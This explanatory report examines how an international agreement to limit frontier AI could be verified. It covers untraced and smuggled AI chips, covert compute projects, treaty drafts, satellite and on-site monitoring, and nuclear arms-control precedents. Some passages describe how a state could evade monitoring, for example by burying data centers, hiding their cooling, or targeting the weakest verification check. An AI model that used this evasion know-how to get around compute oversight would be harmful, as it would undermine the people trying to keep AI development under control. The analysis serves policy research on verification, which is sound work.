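By the end of 2025, chip makers had delivered AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s. Researchers can estimate who bought most of them but cannot locate them all. One rough estimate leaves about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and smugglers had probably taken several hundred thousand into China despite American export controls. An AI agreement would start with this stock already in circulation.

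The ABM Treaty's negotiators had an easier starting point. Large radars stayed where they were built, so each side knew what the other already had and could concentrate on new construction. AI chips are more like interceptors, which a state could store indoors.

### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten write that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Both figures are in H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. When Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents, it put the error at about 5 percent of the total, which also implies about 20 million.

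Whether an estimate counts chips or H100-equivalents matters because inspectors would have to find physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists both, and its figures put an older Nvidia A100 at about 0.32 of an H100. A million H100-equivalents could therefore be about 3.2 million A100s or, at 2.5 each, 400,000 B200s. The A100s would draw about 1.3 GW at their rated power and the B200s about 0.4 GW, before cooling and other equipment. A state that wanted to hide computing power would prefer newer chips, because it would need fewer of them and they would give off less heat in total.

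"Traced" is also too strong a word, because nobody followed individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips mainly from the makers' revenue and average prices. It then divides them among large buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Nvidia, for example, has reported that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI does not track which countries the chips are in.

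Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Chinese customers legally bought about 1.1 million, and 3.4 million are in a category called "Other". This category includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Most of these owners have no obvious reason to hide anything.

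These totals stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has found that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would give

20.2 million × 3.3 ≈ 67 million H100-equivalents

by the end of 2026. The group's data on large sites suggest a lower figure. If all 15.1 GW in that dataset delivered as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2, the sites would have about 18 million H100-equivalents. They make up an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, so the total would be about 39 million. Part of the difference may be chips that owners have received but not yet installed. On either figure, chips delivered this year make up about half of the stock or more.

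### Where the figure of a million unaccounted chips comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten reason that much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, leaving "on the order of a million" untraced. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since it would allow a hidden cluster about as large as Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It is also a judgment, because nobody has done the additional tracing.

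Errors in the accounts can be as large as the amount supposedly missing. The million that Epoch AI removed in April 2026 was Oracle's share of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI had accidentally counted twice. A month earlier, Epoch AI (2026) had cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon released new figures, a reduction of about 740,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. The total also excludes unsold stock held by Nvidia and others, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers of AI chips.

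A more basic weakness is that knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A government could run a secret project on its own territory with chips owned by a well-known company. If 1 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents with named owners were at undeclared sites, those sites would hold 157,000 of them. The problem applies especially to the United States, because five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

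Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can find most sites of this size only if their owners do nothing to hide them. Accounting for chips is no substitute, because inspectors would have to account for 99.5 percent of a total stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to show that 100,000 were not missing, and 99.95 percent to show the same for 10,000.

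Chip makers and governments have sales records that Epoch AI lacks, so they could improve on its public estimates. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 is also uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. They consider a hidden site of 100,000 difficult to achieve, and suggest rewarding whistleblowers because an insider may know about a site that looks ordinary from outside.

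### What smuggling shows about keeping track of chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all AI compute in China.

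Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways. It first added up the chips reported as smuggled or missing in indictments and news stories. These came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all from two cases. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could catalog only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

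The researchers then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25 percent of all smuggling, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption matters more than any other. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 2 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 800,000 at 25 percent, and 250,000 at 80 percent.

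The other method estimated sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who avoided the market. The middle estimate was 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the method based on diverted chips.

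The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but both have very wide ranges. Epoch AI points out that averaging them narrowed the final interval, so the result may look more certain than it is.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's market model also follows the CNAS method.

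Written records reveal only a tiny part of the trade. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers. Six months of purchasing records show that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the usual credentials. Trade data show 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

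At $25,000 a chip, those shipments contained about 540 chips, so the two sets of records together document roughly 600, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's middle estimate. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and thinks the true volume is almost certainly larger. The records prove that these routes exist, but they are weak evidence of how many chips pass along them.

Kondi also found that some owners of Megaspeed, which reportedly imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, may have ties to China. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the U.S. Commerce Department reportedly stalled for months before November 23, 2026, when it put Megaspeed on a list of foreign organizations that face export restrictions.

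Smugglers have to get chips across a border against the wishes of the American government, while a state cheating on an agreement could hide chips it already owns by leaving them off its declaration. But an agreement could require every owner to show its chips to inspectors, which no one can demand of buyers in China today. The Megaspeed case suggests that such inspections would help, since comparing import records with the chips on site revealed a gap of 50,000. The comparison could not show where the missing chips had gone.

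### How a hidden stock shrinks with age

Chips wear out, and a state with a secret stock could not easily order replacements. If a share *f* of the chips fails each year, then after *t* years

chips left = starting number × (1 − *f*)ᵗ.

Sources disagree about how long chips last. Epoch AI says only "several years". Some people who dispute the fears about hidden projects argue that most chips break after about five years of use. If half fail in that time, *f* is about 13 percent, and a stock of 500,000 shrinks to 250,000 after five years and 125,000 after ten. If only 5 percent fail each year, about 300,000 would still work after ten years. The owner could also keep some chips switched off as spares, which would probably make the stock last longer but leave less computing power at the start.

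A hidden stock of chips loses relative value as others add newer chips. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have had about 2.5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world total has since reached 39 to 67 million H100-equivalents, the project would now have about 1 percent.

But an old chip performs as many operations as it did when it was new, while better training methods reduce the number needed. At the middle rate of 2.5-fold a year, a model would take about a 98th as much compute after five years. A project that had lost half its chips could then train that model about

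98 ÷ 2 = 49

times as fast as at the start. Wear would therefore make a hidden project fall behind lawful developers, but would not stop it from eventually training a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. To stop that, the parties would also have to slow research on training methods.

### The hidden project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes the most detailed recent scenario about a hidden stock of chips. In its main proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and delay it until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this deal without predicting that it will happen, but does intend the consequences it describes as predictions.

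In one branch of the story, China keeps a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the start of 2029, the rest of the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The covert project thus has about 0.25% of the world's total, and about 0.5% as much compute as others use for research.

The table below compares this project with other estimates. The last column shows how long each quantity of chips would take to perform 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed. The figure for SpaceXAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

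| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Basis | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed site, lower end | 10,000 | Judgment by Koopmanschap and Barten | 7.9 years |
| Concealed site, upper end | 100,000 | Judgment by Koopmanschap and Barten | 290 days |
| Chips reported as diverted or missing | 282,000 | Indictments and news reports | 103 days |
| Plan A's hidden project | 500,000 | Assumption in a scenario | 58 days |
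| SpaceXAI's compute, end of 2025 | 615,000 | Estimate from the company's data centers | 47 days |
| Smuggled into China by end of 2025 | 660,000 | Reported cases and sales, scaled up by assumption | 44 days |
| Chips unaccounted for | 1 million | Judgment by Koopmanschap and Barten | 29 days |

Smugglers may already have brought more than 500,000 H100-equivalents into China, so there could plausibly be enough chips for a secret project of this size. Collecting them would be harder, because they probably belong to many buyers. The project would also need hundreds of megawatts, so the state would have to disguise very large sites or spread the chips over many small ones.

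The 200 million in the open is a forecast that assumes slower growth than in recent years. To increase from 20.2 million to that level in three years, the world's stock would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold recently. At the recent rate, it would pass 700 million in that time, and the hidden project's share would be even smaller.

The scenario's reassuring conclusion is that the hidden project makes slow progress. One reader calculated from the scenario's dates that the project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044. In the scenario's unrestrained race, companies reach it in 2031, about a year after Plan A's limits would have taken full effect. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what companies could do in about one. The scenario's creators replied that most progress comes from compute, and the project has very little.

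A simple calculation, separate from the scenario's own model, shows how much depends on the relationship between compute and research speed. If speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with a 200th of the compute works at about a 14th of the speed, so a year of work takes about 14 years. If speed rises only with the fourth root, the same work takes less than four years, and the project finishes before 2035. No one has measured this relationship for research at the frontier.

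Critics also point out that Plan A would make all AI research public, so a covert project could use other people's discoveries. Plan A aims to limit this by having lawful developers improve their models mainly through more compute instead of better methods. Experiments give this approach some support, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains in efficiency appeared only at large scale. But others worry that open research could produce a training method so efficient that even a small hidden cluster would be enough.

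The chance of detection is also a judgment. The scenario describes other countries as very likely to discover a project of this size, but gives no detection record to support this. It expresses more confidence about 2040, when it assumes reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify how AI chips are used.

One critic argues that the danger is overstated because governments that feared AI enough to sign such a deal would not want to cheat. One reply is that each country could still gain power by building a slightly better AI than the deal allowed. Fear of AI would lead them to agree on a lower limit but not remove the temptation to exceed it.

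The same critic would prefer to dismantle the world's chip factories, and thinks spies would then have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project. The critic also thinks a hidden AI would do less damage in such a world, because it could not take control of huge data centers and armies of robots. One of Plan A's creators objects that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many. By 2040 the project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient while lawful research stood still.

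### Whether chip factories would make a better chokepoint

Chip factories meet some of the radar tests better than data centers do. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar concentration elsewhere in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processors.

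Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build today. By contrast, a state could install finished chips in a refitted building within months. Inspectors at a few factories and packaging plants could record each chip as it was made and follow it to a declared site. This would work equally well for a low compute threshold, because inspectors would record every chip regardless of the size of the cluster it ended up in. However, a lower threshold would make theft more worthwhile, since a violator would need fewer chips to exceed it.

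Factories are dual-use as well, because the same production lines make processors for phones and ordinary computers. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are more specific to AI chips, so inspectors could learn more at those stages than from the lithography machines alone. But they would have to go inside the plants, whereas satellites were enough to check most of the rules on radars.

China's own chip industry is a greater difficulty. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China by the end of 2025, at least on paper. Outsiders know little about how many chips Huawei makes, and Epoch AI calls its own uncertainty ranges for that number "relatively unprincipled". Rhodium Group, a research firm, projects that under strictly enforced US controls, American compute in 2030 would be 17 times China's if Chinese production grew slowly, but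 only five times if it grew quickly. An agreement would also need inspectors in Chinese chip factories, because control over TSMC and ASML would not reveal what those factories had already made.

States can also stockpile parts. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) and high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect. A state with both could assemble new AI chips after the lithography machines stopped. Inspectors would have to watch the packaging plants and count the stored parts as well as the finished chips.

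Even perfect control of production would cover only new chips. A ban on new radars was valuable for the ABM Treaty because neither side had enough of them for a national defense. But the world already has enough AI chips for many frontier training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search would have to cover every chip made before tracking started.

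Starting early would make the search easier. If inspectors began to register new chips two years before an agreement took effect, and the world's capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the unregistered chips would make up only

1 ÷ 3.3² ≈ 9 percent

of the total by then. They would be just as numerous as before, apart from those that had broken. An agreement that stopped chip production would end this dilution, so any hidden chips would remain a larger part of the world's computing power than if production had continued.

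## How proposed AI agreements use data centers, and what states would have to reveal

The main designs for an AI agreement would require states to declare their large data centers and admit inspectors or monitoring devices. Satellites, which provided most of the verification under the ABM Treaty, would mainly help find undeclared sites. Monitoring that reassures one side can reveal the other's secrets, and a list of data centers can be used to choose targets, difficulties that radars hardly posed.

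The proposals vary in ambition. Wasil and colleagues (2024) described ten verification methods without drafting a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a framework that could apply to many different rules. The most complete text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on large training runs. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would instead let companies in many countries keep improving their models, slowly and in public.

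| | Declared | Role of satellites | Checks inside | After a suspicious finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No inventory of radars | Main means of verification | None | Talks in a joint commission |
| Wasil and colleagues | Data centers and their chips | Search for undeclared sites | Chip identifiers, activity logs, training records | Short-notice inspection; penalties left to later work |
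| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Ownership and use of large groups of chips | Supplementary search for hidden sites | Chip security features, network devices or sensors | Questions, investigation, stricter checks, pauses, partial penalties |
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | One of several ways to find undeclared clusters | Permanent monitoring by people and devices | Explanation within five days, inspection, sanctions, force as a last resort |

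### What states would declare

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to hand over a register of its clusters. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it every 90 days. Before moving any chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

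Under the draft, sites should also be few and easy to reach. Inspectors should be able to get to any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and an international technical body could order a state to gather its chips into fewer places. The ABM Treaty similarly confined the radars around each capital to six small circles. The draft's precedents for the register are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their large warships, and the START I nuclear treaty of 1991, whose parties exchanged coordinates and site diagrams.

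The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. By an estimate cited earlier, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, roughly the power of 100 H100s. If a tenth of them held AI clusters, officials would have to register between 8 and 25 every day. That excludes the many clusters that exceed the draft's limit but draw less than 0.1 MW. Scher and colleagues consider having states declare the largest sites first, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents due within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. They warn that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

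Disclosing where chips are is less sensitive than disclosing what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that a full declaration of use would include model weights, training code and data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. It therefore proposes that computers secured by both sides examine this material and release only the result. Plan A would instead make research open so that other countries could see what is happening.

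### What satellites would still do

Scher and colleagues borrow the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with the other side's national technical means and not to impede them by deliberate concealment. Their draft changes what both promises would mean by counting cyber and signals intelligence, along with satellites, as national technical means. Read literally, the draft would require a state to tolerate some hacking by its rival, provided that the hacking served verification and respected international law. No government is likely to accept that without a narrower definition.

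The concealment clause would also be hard to apply. The ABM Treaty's version did not require changes to current construction practices, but the draft omits this exception. Some commercial data centers already have no visible fans, so the parties would have to agree on whether an ordinary design that hides the cooling counts as concealment.

The draft broadly agrees with open studies about what satellites and other intelligence can find. According to its notes, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide and sites with 10,000 could probably be found. It is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and finding those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Since the threshold for declaration is 16, most of the search would fall to each country's own authorities, who could demand reports, examine sales records and send the police. Those powers help against a company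 that hides chips from its government but do little when a government hides its own, and the draft acknowledges that its assurances may be insufficient in that case.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that this gap matters because a state that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. A verifier has to establish four things: that declared computing took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that declared sites did nothing else, and that no large undeclared sites exist. Suppose the first three checks each catch a violation 90 percent of the time and the search for hidden sites succeeds 30 percent of the time. A careful cheater would build a hidden site, and verifiers would find it about 30 percent of the time, however good the sensors in declared buildings were.

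Satellites help mainly with that last check, and a determined state can evade them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could put a data center underground, place it inside a power plant, or pump its heat into a large body of water. But evasion can leave other evidence. Few companies have experience building underwater data centers, for example, so a state that hired one would have to trust its employees to keep quiet.

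### What inspectors and devices would check inside

The simplest inspection resembles stocktaking. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, look for tampering, and read logs of what the chips had done. Their model is the New START treaty, which allowed Russia and the United States 18 inspections a year, mostly to count and confirm specific weapons. Counting chips is a similar task, but reliable activity logs would probably require chips designed to keep them.

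Scher and colleagues propose going much further. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor declared clusters continuously. If inspectors could not establish that a cluster was obeying the rules, the owner would have to switch it off. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show officials all of its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's experiment, and vice versa.

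Even intrusive nuclear treaties usually stopped short of this. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the perimeter of former missile factories for years. They could weigh vehicles leaving the site and x-ray some of them, but did not enter the buildings. The equivalent at a data center would be to measure power, heat and network traffic from the edge of the site. According to the draft's notes, this would probably not be enough.

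Military and intelligence data centers are the hardest case, since many would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at these sites. This would make the agreement easier to accept, but would also give a cheater a reason to put forbidden work in the least inspected sites.

Confidential Computing, a set of security features that several chip makers already offer, is one way to check data without seeing it. Both sides encrypt their data and agree on a program, the chip runs only that program, and a digital signature confirms where the result came from. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that skilled attackers could break current versions, a weakness that matters more when the attacker is a state that owns the data center.

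### After a suspicious finding

The ABM Treaty set no deadline for answering an accusation, and 50 months passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the visit by members of Congress. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the accused state would have to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation was unsatisfactory and the agreement's Executive Council called for a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice), the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could in principle arrive six days after the first question, well within the five months of warning estimated earlier for a refitted building that is noticed late.

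The weak point is the decision to inspect. A challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Other states could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as the governments behind nuclear inspections tend to do, but they still would not know what was in the building.

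The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 data center facilities in China, so inspectors would need more than 50 years to visit them all at that rate. Satellites would be most useful here, because they can narrow the list to the few facilities worth inspecting.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a series of steps for ambiguous cases. The verifier would ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand stricter monitoring at the suspect site, a temporary pause in its operation, or a partial penalty. Pausing a data center would keep its training run from advancing during the dispute, whereas construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar continued while diplomats argued about it.

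Wasil and colleagues say only that penalties should fit the violation, and leave the rest to later research. Scher and colleagues propose penalties that start with sanctions and escalate to "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the agreement's conditions. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chips first. The draft's notes cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Using force to remove data centers from the United States or China is even harder to imagine, since both have nuclear weapons.

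### Banning research to keep data centers necessary

Large radars remained a chokepoint partly because the ABM Treaty banned mobile and space-based alternatives. Scher and colleagues would keep data centers a chokepoint in the same way, but their ban covers research as well as equipment. It would stop research into training methods that need much less compute, distributed training outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The reason is that, given the trends described earlier, inspectors will have to look for ever smaller sites if such research continues.

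Satellites cannot detect research into better training methods the way they could detect a new type of radar on a test range, so the draft relies on interviews, records of where researchers work, and auditors placed inside sensitive organizations. According to an estimate in its notes, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, with a few hundred people critical to frontier work. That is few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, millions more have basic technical knowledge, and AI systems now do part of the research themselves. A ban also cannot withdraw methods that are already public, such as Google's method for training across distant sites.

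To keep up with any continued progress, the draft provides for a review every three years, compared with every five under the ABM Treaty, and lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days. This emergency power would probably matter more than the reviews, because at the middle rate of progress used earlier, a 290 MW site would shrink below the satellite detection limit before the first review.

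### Why reassurance can be dangerous

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation for why arms control is so rare, which Daley applies to AI. Each state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know that the rival is complying. But the same access can reveal weaknesses that the observer could exploit in a later crisis or war. In simplified form, an agreement is possible only if

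monitoring needed for reassurance ≤ monitoring that is safe to allow.

Most rules on radars required each side to reveal little extra, because the other could check them with photographs it was already taking. The visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar revealed more. The weaknesses that reassured the visitors about the radar's purpose would also have helped someone planning to destroy it. The Soviet Union was willing to reveal them at an unfinished radar, but it would surely have been more reluctant at a working one.

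Nearly everything that helps a verifier at a data center is also useful to a spy. Daley lists what an inspector might want to know: how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what the training run consists of. The other side could use this information to learn how fast a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Analysts could even work out how often a laboratory runs experiments by combining bare statements of compliance with satellite images, job advertisements and purchase records. The other side can also keep the data, so a state has to consider what future AI systems might infer from it.

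Better technology therefore makes agreement easier in one way, by reducing the monitoring needed for reassurance. But it also lets the observer extract more secrets from the same data, which reduces the monitoring a state can safely allow. Daley describes a cycle that can follow. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents use those doubts to demand more proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage.

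To slow this cycle, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. This looks promising because the answers can contain very little information. If a secured computer releases only "pass" or "fail", each answer carries one bit, so a million answers would carry at most 125 kilobytes. The weights of the 300-billion-weight model used as an example earlier take up 600 gigabytes, almost five million times as much, so nobody could rebuild the model from the answers. But even one bit can reveal a secret, such as whether a model can break into military networks.

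So far, researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in only six limited verification tasks, and Daley calls it conjecture that filterability would hold against a state. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but it requires its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Sharing everything helps each government trust the evidence, but it also gives each a large store of data about the other.

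### A bargain of mutual warning

In Daley's example agreement, the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. The agreement is weaker than a ban because it sets no cap on AI development, and only an undeclared large run would violate it.

Such a bargain would be easier to verify through data centers than a ban. The parties could set the declaration threshold high enough that a hidden site would have to be large, and a mistake would mean losing some warning, whereas under a ban it could let through a prohibited model. Timing would still be critical, because a system that finds a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides, as Daley puts it, "information, not a warning". If a training run lasted three months or less, inspectors would need evidence while it was going on, a fast challenge procedure, and consequences agreed beforehand, such as tighter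 inspection or a loss of market access.

Whether states would want this bargain depends on how much they think a lead in AI is worth. Both sides would value warning if each expects the race to continue, doubts that a small lead would last, and fears the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. If a large enough lead brings permanent dominance, the leading state has no reason to warn its rival. The National Institute for Public Policy raises a related objection to AI arms control in general, arguing that China is behind in both models and hardware and would gain from any agreement that slowed everyone else while it caught up. This objection applies less to a bargain without caps, which would not slow anyone, but the leader would still reveal more than it learned.

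Mutual warning could also be a first step. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their full ban that includes a stage in which the United States and China confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers every year and announce major training runs in advance. By the time they negotiated limits, each would have some experience of whether the other's declarations matched what its own analysts could see.

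### What nuclear verification can teach

AI proposals often borrow from nuclear agreements without distinguishing between two kinds, which Panda (2026) separates in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon. Under the first kind, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, chiefly by detecting in time whether anyone has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. The second kind, arms control treaties, lets states check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, using methods that range from very intrusive inspection to entirely remote sensors.

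Verification under the ABM Treaty was entirely between governments, because governments owned the radars. Companies own most AI data centers, so under an AI agreement each government would have to make sure that its companies were not diverting chips and also convince the other government that it was not diverting them itself. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the register and permanent monitoring resemble a government's checks on companies, while the challenge inspections and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts resemble checks between governments.

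Panda also warns that definitions are tedious and critical. For example, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if connections faster than 25 gigabits a second join them, or if they work on the same task. The speed threshold alone would miss training of the kind that Google carried out in 2026 over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The third condition covers it, but an outside observer can't see whether distant chips are working on the same task. Small changes in hardware can also determine who has to register. A participant in the INTELLECT-1 run, with eight H100s, would have been under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A participant in Covenant-72B, with eight B200s, would have had about 20 and would have needed to register.

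Panda judges that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and an episode that Daley recounts supports this. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than any scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

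Opponents of a nuclear test ban later argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out unnoticed. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that AI thresholds will provoke the same kind of dispute. Hidden data centers and distributed training are real possibilities, so anyone who wants to block an agreement can present the worst case as the likely one. Planning for the worst case can be very expensive, as it was when the Pentagon prepared for a "greater than expected" Soviet defense in the 1960s.

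Governments sign some agreements they cannot verify. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and considers them fragile for that reason. Governments could instead follow the 1963 treaty and limit only what they can check. An AI agreement that relied on satellites would then cover only the largest training runs.

Technical work can begin before political conditions allow an agreement. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades testing ideas used in the monitoring system of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, and American and Soviet scientists conducted two joint verification experiments, the first at the Nevada Test Site. AI changes too quickly for a program of that length, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that researchers can revise, perhaps without official negotiators at first.

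### Known sites can be attacked

The features that make a building easy to verify also make it easy to attack. American nuclear war plans counted Soviet missile-defense radars among their targets, and large data centers are as fixed and fragile as those radars. In October 2026, strikes hit data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that an adversary could use declarations to choose targets, but argues that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk, and that states can rely on deterrence and protective construction. Declarations would add little to the danger for the largest data centers, since Epoch AI already publishes the locations of 96 sites, but they would expose smaller and military sites much more. A state that feared attack might also bury or scatter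 its chips, which would make verification harder even if the state did not intend to cheat.

Others see this vulnerability as useful. Scher and colleagues want chips kept at known sites partly so that other states can disable them if a party tries to break out of the agreement. Plan A is designed to create what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which states could destroy each other's computing hardware. This resembles the mutual vulnerability that the ABM Treaty preserved. If each side can destroy the other's data centers, neither can expect to win by secretly racing ahead at a known site.

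A threat to strike data centers may be more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because the strike need not kill many people. For the same reason, a government might be more tempted to carry it out. A state that lost its data centers would still have its missiles and could strike the attacker's data centers in return, which should discourage a first strike. But a state can threaten only the sites it knows about. A state with a large hidden cluster could destroy its rival's data centers, lose its own declared ones, and still have more computing power left than its rival. Mutual vulnerability therefore cannot replace the search for hidden sites.

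Daley doubts that the nuclear comparison extends this far. Strategic arms control depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. If one side believes that winning the AI race would make it permanently dominant, it may see no reason to accept parity or shared vulnerability.

### Where the governments stand

None of these designs has become a treaty. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, but that commitment involves no monitoring of data centers. In late July 2025, each government published its intentions on AI, and according to the National Institute for Public Policy, they reached opposite conclusions. Scher and colleagues wrote later that year that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In September 2026, Panda expected politics to remain the main obstacle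 to verification.

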